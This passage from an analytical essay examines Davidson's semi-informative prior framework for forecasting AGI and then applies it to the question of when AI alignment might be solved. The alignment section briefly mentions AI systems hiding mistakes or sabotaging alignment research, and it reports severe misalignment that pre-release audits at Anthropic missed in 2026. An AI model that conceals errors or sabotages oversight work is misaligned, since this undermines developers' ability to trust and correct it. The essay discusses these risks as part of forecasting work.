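The evolution-based rule gains weight because it counts almost no trials before 2020, so under it the probability of failure up to then was close to 1. The gain is justified only if the forecaster would have given this late start the same initial weight in 1956. Anyone who adopts a late start partly because AGI has taken so long is counting the same evidence twice.

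Averaging the rules hides how much their forecasts differ. A mixture of three rules with forecasts from 1.5% to 18% gives 5.4% for 2036, and so does a single rule with N = 217. The two are equivalent for someone who chooses the action with the highest expected value. But someone who wants to avoid plans that would be disastrous under even one plausible rule needs to see the separate forecasts.

### Why the weights can't stay fixed

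Davidson at first thought revising the weights was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictory probabilities. In his example, Alex considers two theories about a red button. Under one, each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound, and under the other, the button never makes a sound. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes these weights.

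Alex must think there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound. But he also gives each press a 25% chance of making one, however many silent presses have come before. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance of a sound in the first three presses. So Alex thinks a sound is more likely in the first three presses than in all presses put together.

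By his figures, Alex should pay 58 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if one of the first three presses makes a sound, and sell for 50 cents a ticket worth a dollar if any press ever does. Someone who takes the other side of both bets wins at least about 8 cents from him, whatever the button does.

Revising the weights removes the contradiction. After one silent press, the weight on the 50% theory falls to 1/3, so the next press has a 1/6 chance of making a sound. After two silent presses, the weight is 1/5 and the chance is 1/10. The chance of a sound in the first three presses is then 44%, which is below 50%.

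The three-rule forecast for AGI has the same fault if the weights stay fixed. Averaging the rules' 16-year forecasts gives 9.5%, but averaging their yearly chances and combining the 16 years gives 9.7%. The two methods should agree, and with revised weights both give 5.4%.

### Impossibility as one more rule

Every rule so far implies that people will eventually reach the goal if they increase their efforts without limit. To allow for an impossible goal, the forecaster can add a rule under which every trial fails. Failure never counts against this rule, so its weight can only rise until someone succeeds.

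Suppose the initial weights are 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on a rule with N = 300. Under that rule, the probability of 64 failures is 299/363, or 82%, so its weight falls to 0.8 × 0.82, or 0.66. The weight on impossibility stays at 0.20, which is 23% of the new total. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 77% of the rule's 4.2%, or 3.2%.

The table repeats the calculation for higher first-trial probabilities. The last row extends Davidson's results to Laplace's rule.

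| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility in 2020, starting from 20% | Chance by 2036 with that weight | Chance by 2036 with no weight on impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 1/2 | 94% | 1.1% | 20% |

Beyond a certain point, raising the first-trial probability lowers the forecast. A high first-trial probability implies that AGI, if possible, would probably have arrived by now, so its absence suggests that it isn't possible. With these weights, the forecast peaks at 8.2%, when N is 33.

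Davidson finds the largest of these shifts implausible, since 64 years of failure should not convince anyone that AGI is probably impossible. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20, and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. The argument depends on starting with a 20% weight on AGI being impossible. If the starting weight were 2%, 64 years of failure would raise it to only 14%, even with a first-trial probability of 1/10.

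Allowing for impossibility may also be a reason to raise the first-trial probability. If a forecaster chose N = 300 to give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in its first century, allowing for impossibility lowers that chance to 20%. Changing N to 221 restores the 25% and brings the forecast for 2036 back up to 4.0%, close to its original value. Forecasts for the distant future change much more, because the chance that AGI ever arrives can no longer exceed 76%.

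Davidson would give an initial weight of about 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Most relevant experts think AGI is feasible, and human beings show that general intelligence can exist. The philosopher's stone has neither expert support nor an existing example, so the possibility that it is impossible should start with far more weight.

### A spike at zero

The weight on impossibility adds a spike at exactly zero to the smooth curve of the prior over p. A beta distribution alone can put a lot of probability very close to zero but none on zero itself.

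There is a good argument that realistic priors should usually have such spikes. If a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, people naturally suspect that it has two heads, not that it has a small chance of landing tails. Someone who initially gave only a 1% chance that the coin was two-headed, and otherwise used Laplace's rule, should now put that chance at about 50%. Similarly, people may never solve a long-unsolved problem with the methods and concepts they have.

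In a stronger version of this argument, people solve problems either quickly or not at all, so more time hardly helps after a short initial period. This would matter for AI alignment, where some hope that slower AI progress would give people more time to notice dangerous flaws. The reasoning is that noticing a flaw depends on knowing what questions to ask, and most adults rarely learn new ways of asking them, so someone who hasn't noticed the flaw within minutes probably never will.

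But the stronger claim doesn't follow from the spike. The spike determines what share of problems will stay unsolved forever, while the rest of the prior determines how long the others take. In the table above, with the same 20% spike, 64 years of failure make impossibility 67% likely if N is 10, but only 23% likely if N is 300. To conclude that more time hardly helps, one would also have to show that few problems are of intermediate difficulty.

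A prior for a research goal can reasonably have a spike at zero, but not a gap between "soon" and "never". The point about knowing what to ask is not enough to justify that gap. It may be true of most people with a faulty household appliance, but researchers are not typical, and a field can learn over decades what none of its members knew at the start. People can also narrow down a problem without understanding its cause, as the Romans did when they connected malaria with bad air. Many of the technologies and conjectures in the reference classes for AGI also took researchers several decades or longer.

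It makes little practical difference whether the spike is at exactly zero. A rule with N = 10,000 gives AGI only a 0.16% chance by 2036, so for forecasts of a few decades it is almost the same as assuming AGI is impossible. The weight on "impossible" can therefore include the view that the goal is possible but would take many thousands of years.

### Goals with several parts

Some goals consist of several achievements. To forecast when people will have found a unified theory of physics, put someone on Mars and built a tower over a kilometre high, a forecaster would naturally estimate the probability of each separately and multiply them. Davidson suggests that AGI may be similar, since it requires one or more systems to match people at driving, teaching, consulting and nearly everything else. Solving alignment may also have several parts.

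In his compound model, each part has its own semi-informative prior with the same inputs, and the parts are independent. If there are k parts and v = 1, the chance of finishing all of them within n trials is

(n/(N − 1 + n))ᵏ

Adding parts without changing N makes the goal harder. But Davidson already allowed for this when he chose 1/300, partly because the technologies in his reference classes probably had several parts too. To avoid counting the difficulty twice, he keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25% and adjusts N for each part to match. With two parts, each needs about a 50% chance in the first century, so N for each is about 100.

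The forecast for 2036 then rises slightly:

| | One part, N = 300 | Two parts, N = 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success by 2020 | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Chance of success by 2036 | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Chance by 2036, given failure by 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% |

Two independent parts are very unlikely to both succeed in the first few years. Since the total probability for the century is fixed, the probability removed from those years moves to later ones, including 2020 to 2036. With 100 parts, the forecast rises to 6.9%. This shift toward later years is more realistic than the basic model, which makes 1956 the most likely year for success.

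The forecast also depends on the assumption that, in 2020, the forecaster knows only that at least one part is unfinished. In the two-part model, there is a 56% chance that one part is unfinished and a 44% chance that both are. The chance of completing the goal by 2036 is 8.9% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. Nearly all of the 5.4% forecast therefore comes from the possibility that one part is already finished.

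The forecast also depends on the period over which the chance of success is held fixed. Suppose someone starts with N = 1000 and splits the goal into 100 parts, but fixes the chance of success in the first 500 years instead of the first 100. The forecast for 2036 falls from 1.5% to about 0.1%, because finishing so many parts within a century is now extremely unlikely. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in this view of AGI, but allows for it by putting more weight on impossibility.

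### When several parts remain

The forecast probability can fall sharply if the forecaster knows that several parts are still missing. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's inputs, N = 2 and v = 1, and supposes that researchers have worked on every remaining part since 1956. Each part then has a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of success by 2036. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed by then is the product of their individual chances.

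| Parts remaining in 2020 | Chance of finishing by 2036 | Chance of finishing by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Three missing parts are enough to bring the forecast below 1%, even with a first-trial probability that is far too optimistic. The chance for the next century falls much less, because all three have more time to succeed.

Davidson also suggests that assuming work on the remaining parts began only about five years ago could produce a low forecast. He didn't model this, and with the same inputs the assumption raises the forecast. After five failures, each part has a 73% chance of success in the next 16 years, and the chance that all three succeed is 38%. A short history lowers the forecast only if the first-trial probability for each part is low.

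These results depend heavily on the strong assumption that the parts are independent. Suppose researchers have finished 997 of a goal's 1,000 parts. Under independence, those successes don't change the forecast for the last three, which is still 0.8%, although most people would take them as a sign that the last three are manageable.

Even a small chance that the parts are connected raises the forecast substantially. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three remaining parts all depend on the same breakthrough, which has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The forecast is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.8%, or about 2.7%, more than three times the 0.8% forecast for independent parts. For AGI, a single general learning method might well provide several of the missing abilities at once. Independence is easier to defend for achievements that need different knowledge and different people, such as the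 theory of physics and the tower.

Connections between the parts can also lower the forecast. If the parts are likely to be about equally hard, failure on one is evidence that the others are hard too. Which way the forecast should move therefore depends on whether the parts share a solution or only a level of difficulty, and on whether researchers have already finished any similar parts.

By contrast, a goal with several alternative routes requires only one of them to work. Two independent routes with a 4.2% chance each would give an 8.3% chance of success by 2036. Davidson leaves such goals to future work. Here, too, a forecaster should check whether the reference class already accounts for the extra routes before raising the forecast.

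### Steps in order

Some parts of a goal can't begin until others are finished. Davidson also tried a sequential model, in which researchers complete at most one step per trial and the difficulty of each step is independent of the others. Success therefore takes at least as many trials as there are steps. The model has no simple formula, so he ran simulations.

The results resemble those of the compound model but are more extreme. If the chance of AGI in the first century is fixed, the yearly chance stays low for longer and then rises higher. With ten steps, it overtakes the yearly chance in the basic model after about 50 years. From then on, the two yearly chances stay within a factor of about two of each other because, as in the compound model, only one step may remain.

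With enough steps, the sequential model could justify a very low forecast for 2036. Davidson rejects this use for AGI because he doesn't think anyone in 1956 could reasonably have been sure that it required too many steps to finish by 2020.

Knowing which step researchers have reached would change the calculation more than it does in the compound model. A step that no one could begin before 2015 has no earlier failures to count, so each step needs its own start date and count of trials. The chance of success by 2036 would then be low mainly because several steps must be completed one after another in 16 years, and much less because of the record since 1956.

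## Testing how much the answer depends on each input

Davidson tests the framework by changing one input at a time and recalculating the chance of AGI by 2036. His first test starts from a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success (Laplace's values), a start date of 1956 and calendar-year trials. These inputs give a 20% chance.

| Input changed | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
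|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1800, 1956, 2000 | 7% to 43% |
| Trial definition | Several, including one researcher-year | 14% to 71% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5, 1 | 11% to 20% |
| First-trial probability | 1/2, 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000, 1/10,000 | 0.1% to 20% |

(The formula gives 0.16% for the lowest figure, which Davidson prints as 1/1000.)

Davidson warns readers not to trust these numbers, because all but the last row assume a first-trial probability of 1/2, which is much too high. He uses the test only to show that the first-trial probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and can lower the forecast far more than any other input can.

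With v = 1, the chance of success is m/(N − 1 + n + m), where n is the number of past failures and m the number of future trials. When N is 2, N − 1 contributes only 1 to the denominator of 81, so any input that changes how many past failures count has an exaggerated effect on the forecast. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 cuts the denominator from 81 to 37 and more than doubles the forecast. When N is 300, the same change cuts the denominator from 379 to 335 and raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

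The 71% forecast has the same cause. When N is 2 and each researcher-year is a trial, the forecast is almost exactly the share of all research up to 2036 that is done after 2020. So 71% implies that total research grows about 3.4-fold in those 16 years, or 8% a year. At the 11% growth that Davidson uses later, the forecast would be 81%.

The ranges in the table also depend on how far Davidson moved each input. He varied the first-trial probability by a factor of 5,000 and the number of virtual successes by a factor of two. Doubling each quantity in the formula is a fairer comparison. At Laplace's values, doubling N lowers the forecast only from 19.8% to 19.3%, while doubling the number of past failures lowers it to 11%. With N = 300, doubling N has the larger effect, lowering the forecast from 4.2% to 2.4%, while doubling the past failures lowers it only to 3.6%. Doubling the number of future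 trials raises the forecast to 8.1%, a slightly larger proportional change than doubling N makes. The first-trial probability still matters most for calendar-year trials, because a forecaster could easily be wrong about N by a factor of three or more, while the number of future trials is known to be 16, one for each year from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036.

### Around the central case

Davidson returns to each input later in his report, using more plausible values for the others. Together, those results give a second test around his central case for calendar years.

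| Input changed | New value | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/300, 1956, v = 1, calendar years | 4.2% |
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| First-trial probability | 1/100 | 8.9% |
| Start date | 2000 | 4.8% |
| Start date | 5000 BC, with ancient years weighted | 2.7% to 3.1% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Trial definition | 1% more researcher-years | 8% |
| Trial definition | 1% more compute in the largest training run | 15% |

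The start date and the number of virtual successes affect the forecast only through past failures. Ignoring all 64 failures would still give a forecast of only 5.1%, so neither input can raise the central case much above 5%. Changing N from 1,000 to 100, however, cuts the denominator from 1,079 to 179.

Changing the trial definition can raise the forecast more than changing the first-trial probability, at least within the ranges Davidson favours. The 15% for compute is partly due to late start dates, but the model that starts in 1956 still gives 10%, while raising the first-trial probability to 1/100 gives 8.9%. Someone could therefore argue for a 15% forecast mainly by defining trials in terms of compute.

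### Changing two inputs at once

Changing one input at a time doesn't show the effect of changing several together. Davidson's results for different trial definitions let readers check some combinations.

| Case | 1956 and v = 1 | With v = 0.5 | With a start date of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Calendar years, 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% |
| Researcher-years, 1/300, 11% growth | 7.9% | 5.8% | 10% |
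| Researcher-years, 1/100, 16% growth | 15% | 8.8% | 25% |

Changing the start date adds 0.6 points in the top row and 10 points in the bottom row. Past failures make up 17% of the denominator in the top row and 59% in the bottom row, so removing most of them makes much more difference in the bottom row.

In the bottom row, AI research grows by 16% a year, so each year counts as about 3.5 years of normal research. The 64 years to 2020 count as 226 failures and the next 16 years count as 56 trials, so the forecast is 56/(99 + 226 + 56), or 15%. Counting from 2000 leaves 71 failures, which raises the forecast to 56/(99 + 71 + 56), or 25%.

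The 25% is hard to defend without a good argument for the late start date. On this measure, there were 155 failures between 1956 and 2000. With v = 1, anyone who had counted them would have had an estimate below 1/155 per normal year by 2000, however optimistic they were in 1956, but the forecast requires 1/100. The 12% for calendar years is easier to accept because it is equivalent to starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/56, which is just within the limit of 1/50 that Davidson regards as defensible.

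Davidson takes a late start date and v = 0.5 about equally seriously and treats their effects as cancelling. They do roughly cancel in the top three rows, but in the bottom row one adds 10 points and the other removes 6. He accepts that a reader who finds one change much more plausible than the other could reach a substantially different forecast.

### The low, central and high estimates

For each of his final estimates, Davidson uses a hyperprior whose initial weights he sets by intuition.

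| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date for calendar and researcher-years | 1956 | 1956 | 2000 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth of AI research per year | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
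| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson considers the low and high estimates quite extreme, because the low one combines several cautious choices and the high one combines several bold ones. He thinks they are reasonable bounds, but they reflect only what he finds plausible. A sceptic who starts from 1/10,000 will get an estimate below the low one.

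The central estimate is less sensitive than its parts. Davidson reports that using v = 0.5 throughout lowers it from 7.3% to 6.6%, and that starting the calendar-year and researcher-year rules in 2000 raises it only to 7.4%. (His listed inputs give about 8.1% if both rules start in 2000, and 7.4% if only the calendar-year rule does.)

It is quite sensitive to one rule that neither of the tests above varies. Recalculating the central estimate from his inputs gives 7.4%, which breaks down as follows:

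- 2.9 points from the compute rule based on evolution
- 2.1 points from researcher-years
- 1.4 points from calendar years
- 1.1 points from the other two compute rules

The evolution rule accounts for almost 40% of the forecast, though its initial weight is 15%, partly because it has a late start date. Dropping the rule and rescaling the other weights lowers the central estimate to about 5.5%.

Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI is assumed not to have arrived by 2025. No system met his definition by then, so the lower figure now applies, but it still relies on his 2020 compute forecast, which actual training runs have exceeded.

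### Is Laplace's rule inside the range?

Commenting on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Nuño Sempere questioned whether Laplace's rule was really too high. He calculated that if one rules out AGI until 2028, the rule gives about 10% by 2036. This is inside Davidson's range of 1% to 18% and close to his central 8%. (Sempere held the yearly chance at 1/73. Letting it fall after each failure gives 9.9%.)

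Davidson replied that he calculated the 8% by ruling out AGI only until the end of 2020. If he also rules it out until 2028, his central estimate is about 4% and the top of his range is 9%. Under the same assumption, Laplace's rule gives more than twice his central estimate and slightly more than the top of his range. He also reaches 9% only by forecasting fast growth in research and compute, which does not affect the result of Laplace's rule when each trial is a calendar year.

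Davidson added that anyone who had initially divided their weight between Laplace's rule and more cautious ones would by now give Laplace's almost no weight. For example, an even split in 1956 between Laplace's rule and the 1/300 rule would have left Laplace's with less than 2% of the weight in 2020.

Sempere also suspected double counting. He argued that people call AGI "highly ambitious" because nobody has achieved it in 65 years, so using that description to lower the first-trial probability counts the failures twice. Davidson answered that the description already fitted in 1956, because AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures may have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, in which case the range is too low. Testing values inside the range can't reveal this weakness.

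Sempere also questions whether the failures are evidence at all. If an early AGI had been dangerous enough, nobody would be here to observe it, so the fact that AGI hasn't arrived may be weaker evidence than it seems. This would matter a great deal under Laplace's rule, but in Davidson's central case for calendar years it could raise the forecast to 5.1% at most.

### Does the constant-chance model drive the result?

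Every test so far keeps the same model, in which each trial has the same unknown chance of success. In Appendix 12 of his report, Davidson argues that his results depend on the inputs and would not change much under another model. He starts from the probability, as judged before any effort, that success comes on exactly the nth trial. With v = 1 this is approximately

(N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)²

The question is whether a different curve would give a different forecast.

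Davidson expects a difference of less than a factor of two, as long as one keeps the same views about how hard AGI looked at the start, how much the failures should count, and how fast research and compute will grow. The only exception he can think of is a curve that makes AGI unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036, and he thinks no one in 1956 could have justified one.

To support this, he considers how the curve could change shape:

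- **It could fall faster.** A smaller v makes the curve fall as fast as one likes, so the framework already covers this.
- **It could fall more slowly, or not at all.** A flat curve gives 5.3% instead of 4.2% when the first-trial probability is 1/300. When it is 1/100, a flat curve gives 16% instead of 8.9%, which is nearly a factor of two.
- **It could rise before it falls.** The framework can't produce this directly, but goals with several parts can. With the chance for the first century held fixed, they give 5.4% to 6.9%.

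Davidson admits that the argument is "not water-tight" and lists 11 other distributions that he had looked at only very briefly. One of them, the Lomax distribution, is the continuous version of his own. After effort n, its chance of success per unit of effort is v/(vN + n), which equals 1/(N + n/v).

The log-normal distribution, also on his list, is a real alternative. It applies a bell curve to the logarithm of the time required, so its width shows how many orders of magnitude the uncertainty spans. The table compares it with Davidson's curve and with a known, constant yearly chance. These are new calculations that count calendar years from 1956 and assume no success by 2020. One column fixes the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, and the other fixes the median wait at 299 years.

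| Distribution of the total time needed | Chance by 2036, first century fixed at 25% | Chance by 2036, median fixed at 299 years |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, with v = 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Constant yearly chance | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Log-normal, 90% range spanning a factor of 720 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Log-normal, 90% range spanning a factor of 27 | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Log-normal, 90% range spanning a factor of 5 | 7.7% | 0.3% |

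Davidson's claim holds in every case when the chance of success in the first century is fixed. When the median is fixed instead, the claim fails badly for the narrowest distribution. Someone with that distribution would have been 90% sure in 1956 that AGI would take between about 130 and 680 years, and so would have thought success by 2036 very unlikely.

Davidson can reply that nobody was entitled to such confidence, and he limits his claim to curves that express deep ignorance. The argument seems right for a forecaster who is that ignorant, but it doesn't work for someone who has good reason to expect a wait of a few centuries and is fairly sure of it. For that person, the width of the distribution matters more than any choice of N within Davidson's range.

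A factor of two matters here. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years also roughly doubles the central forecast, and Davidson treats that choice as important.

### The academic reviews

Three sets of comments by academics accompany the report, with Davidson's responses. Hájek and Strasser discuss the assumption that AI research is a series of trials with a constant chance of success. Davidson's main defence in the report itself is Appendix 12, and he addresses the issue at greater length in his response to them.

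Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), dated three months before the report came out, opens with a complaint about presentation. It says that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions and conclusions clearly in the abstract and introduction, so readers who trust the authors to avoid errors can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, it says, readers have to search for important assumptions.

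The published report still has this problem to some extent. Davidson's summary of the low estimate doesn't mention that it uses v = 0.5, which appears only in an appendix. The appendix also gives 11% as the growth rate for researcher-years in the high estimate, while the main text gives 16%. A rate of 16% reproduces his high estimate of 18%, and 11% gives about 17%. Readers would also have to recalculate the central estimate to find out how much of it comes from the evolution rule.

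The computer scientist Joseph Halpern objected to representing this kind of uncertainty with a single probability measure. He wanted a way to distinguish a coin we know is fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. With a single measure, the natural choice is to give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases.

The number of virtual successes, v, partly captures this distinction. Suppose two forecasters both start with N = 2, one with v = 1 and the other with v = 1,000. After ten tails in a row, the first puts the chance of heads at 1/12 and the second at almost 1/2. But before the first toss both say 1/2, and someone who hears only that number can't tell how firmly each forecaster holds it. Halpern acknowledged that using several weighted priors partly addresses the problem. Averaging them into one number brings the problem back, so Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is a better response to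 Halpern than the central estimate of 8%.

Readers have disagreed about how damaging the reviews are. A critic called all three strongly negative, meaning that someone who agreed with them would not use the report's reasoning to make decisions. A defender replied that the passages quoted from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser were mostly about excessive precision and the use of a single measure, and gave no indication of whether the estimate was too high or too low. Halpern also said the report seemed to be the most serious attempt to estimate when AGI will arrive.

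### Testing the framework on past predictions

Davidson proposes a back-test to check whether the framework is well calibrated, which sensitivity tests don't measure. This would involve listing the developments that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century, applying the framework to each, and checking whether, for example, those it gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time.

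Even a short list could be informative. Suppose it contains 30 goals on which serious work began in 1920. With v = 1 and calendar-year trials, the expected number of successes by 2000 is about 13 if N is 100, 6 if N is 300, and 2 if N is 1,000. Six successes would then be good evidence for a value near 300 if the goals succeeded or failed independently. Many would not, because developments such as cheap electronics made several old ambitions possible at about the same time, so the list would provide less evidence than 30 independent cases.

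The list of goals would have to come from documents written at the time, to avoid selection effects. Someone would also have to choose N for each goal without using what happened afterwards, which is hard when they already know that antibiotics worked and airships did not become the normal way to cross the Atlantic.

Davidson also suggests estimating the first-trial probability from predictions made between 1850 and 1920, by checking what share of the most ambitious ones came true. A forecaster who does this would need a separate set of predictions for the back-test, because if the first-trial probability was already chosen to match a success rate, the framework would predict that rate well.

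A good result would support using 1/300 for ambitious goals in general, but AGI could still be much harder or easier than most of them. The fact that AGI has not arrived since 2020 adds very little evidence. The fall in Davidson's central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6% implies that it gave AGI only about a 3.6% chance of arriving by 2025, so we would expect no AGI by then under both his inputs and far more sceptical ones.

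## A worked estimate for solving AI alignment

Davidson makes no estimate for solving AI alignment, and nobody else appears to have published one using his framework. The estimate here only illustrates how his inputs would apply to alignment.

The nearest published attempt, *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), estimates how many person-years of work alignment needs and how many have already been spent. It guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. A semi-informative prior leaves out such guesses about progress, but the essay's figures for past effort are useful for counting trials.

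### Two criteria for success

The first-trial probability depends on what counts as solving alignment. AI companies have already solved it by a loose enough standard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He worries about later systems, so a useful forecast needs a criterion that covers them.

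A strong criterion for solving alignment is a method that makes AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. No such method existed when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to look for one. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI expected this to fail for systems much smarter than the people rating them.

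Hubinger attributes the difficulty to a lack of reliable feedback on work too complex for anyone to judge. Developers can find and fix each fault when a person can read what a system did and tell whether it was acceptable, but without that feedback they have no reliable way to find the faults. He thinks researchers have yet to face this problem, because people can still understand what current systems do by reading it.

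A weaker criterion is that AI systems are safe enough for people to trust them with alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this as its intermediate goal. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with one of the team's leaders, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and using it to solve the rest of the problem. To meet this criterion, developers need both a system that produces good research and strong evidence that the system isn't hiding mistakes or sabotaging the work.

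They don't have that evidence yet. After investigating cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

N can't be smaller for the strong criterion than for the weaker one, because a method that works on systems more capable than people should also work on a system that matches a human researcher. For the weaker criterion, a range from 1/100 to 1/50 seems reasonable because researchers can already test their ideas on real systems and check much of the work, and companies would profit from success. With v = 1, this range gives a 50% chance of success within about 50 to 100 years of effort. For the strong criterion, a range from 1/1000 to 1/300 is more suitable and gives a 9% to 25% chance of success in the first century.

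These ranges would be too far apart if meeting the weaker criterion quickly led to meeting the strong one. Suppose the weaker criterion has a first-trial probability of 1/50 and a start date of 2022, which gives it a 16% chance of being met by the end of 2036. If trusted AI researchers would then meet the strong criterion by the same date in half of those cases, it has an 8% chance, equivalent to a first-trial probability of about 1/113. If they would do so in only a fifth of those cases, the chance is 3.2%, and the first-trial probability is back at 1/300.

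Hubinger supports using AI systems for this work but gives several reasons to doubt that it will be enough:

- When the hard problems arrive, alignment research will probably still need a lot of human work.
- Making the AI researcher trustworthy may itself require solving some of the hard problems.
- People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask the AI researcher for, or how well it is doing.
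- Companies in a race may not give it enough time.

If he is right, a fifth is closer than a half.

### Three start dates

The earliest plausible start date is 2000, when the organisation that became MIRI was founded. *How hard a problem is alignment* counts from 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* was published. But only a handful of people worked on alignment for the next decade, which is hardly a serious scientific field, so a forecaster who takes N from Davidson's main reference class should not count those years in full.

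In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the problem to a much larger audience. Most of today's field formed after the book. Of 70 organisations, research groups and individual researchers in a 2025 list of technical AI safety work, only five were active by 2014. This makes 2014 the start date that best matches a first-trial probability based on scientific fields.

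The case for 2022 is that researchers then gained systems they could try their methods on. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Before then, according to *How hard a problem is alignment*, most alignment researchers thought about AI systems in the abstract, or about systems that learned entirely by trial and error, such as game-playing programs. Few had talked to a language model. On this view, their failure to solve alignment before 2022 is weak evidence of how hard it is now.

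Like Davidson's hardware argument for starting the AGI estimate in 2000, this argument relies on evidence about AI that a semi-informative prior is supposed to exclude. It also gives too little weight to earlier work, since some of the methods companies now use on language models predate ChatGPT.

### The estimate in calendar years

By the end of 2026, researchers will have failed for 26 years if we count from 2000, 12 years if we count from 2014, or 4 years if we count from 2022. With v = 1, the chance of success in the following ten years is 10/(N − 1 + n + 10), where n is the number of years of failure. The table gives the results.

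| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 2014 | Start in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| 1/100 | 7.4% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The chance of meeting the weaker criterion by the end of 2036 is therefore between 7% and 16%, and the chance of meeting the strong one is between 1% and 3%. The criterion affects the forecast much more than the start date does, because the field is so young that even the earliest date adds only 26 failures, few compared with an N of 300.

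The start date matters most in the top row, where a late start also needs the most justification. Starting in 2022 at 1/50 is equivalent to starting in 2000 at 1/28 and counting the next 22 years as failures. A forecaster who would not have given alignment a 1/28 chance in 2000 can use the 16% estimate only by arguing that those years were uninformative.

For the strong criterion, even 2022 is arguably too early a start date, because systems more capable than people at most intellectual work don't exist yet. If no method can succeed until they do, and they arrive at the end of 2031, only five of the next ten years count as trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no earlier failures, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 5/304, or 1.6%. This later start halves the forecast, whereas moving the start date from 2000 to 2022 hardly changes it. But researchers might find a method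 before the systems exist and confirm it afterwards, in which case the earlier years should count.

### Counting researcher-years

Alignment research has grown much faster than most fields, so counting the amount of research instead of the number of years raises the forecast. The 2025 list has about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety, and their number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Both figures are rough, because the list leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way and includes work on security and forecasting that does little for alignment.

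*How hard a problem is alignment* tries to correct for the omissions by including part-time work and research at universities. It estimates the total so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. Most of these figures come from rough estimates by AI models, which differed by more than a factor of two. As a check, a workforce of 600 that has grown by 21% a year implies a total of about 3,100 person-years, slightly below the bottom of the range.

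This uncertainty matters less than one might expect because a trial is defined as a 1% increase in total research, so the number of trials depends on the total's growth rate, not its size.

This calculation uses growth of 25% a year, slightly above the measured rate. The number of safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences has grown more than 100-fold since 2019, or over 90% a year, but the number of papers can grow much faster than the number of researchers.

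Davidson's figure for normal growth is 4.3% a year. At 25%, each year contains 5.3 times as many trials as a normal year (ln 1.25/ln 1.043). The 12 years since 2014 therefore count as 64 years of normal research, and the next ten count as 53. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is

53/(299 + 64 + 53)

which is about 13%, compared with 3% in calendar years. The other first-trial probabilities give 32% for 1/50, 25% for 1/100 and 4.8% for 1/1000. The weaker criterion now has a chance of between 25% and 32%, and the strong one has a chance of between 5% and 13%.

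If the fields in the reference class normally grow at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the 13% estimate falls to 7.5%. A start date of 2000 is hard to use with this definition because the total was so close to zero then.

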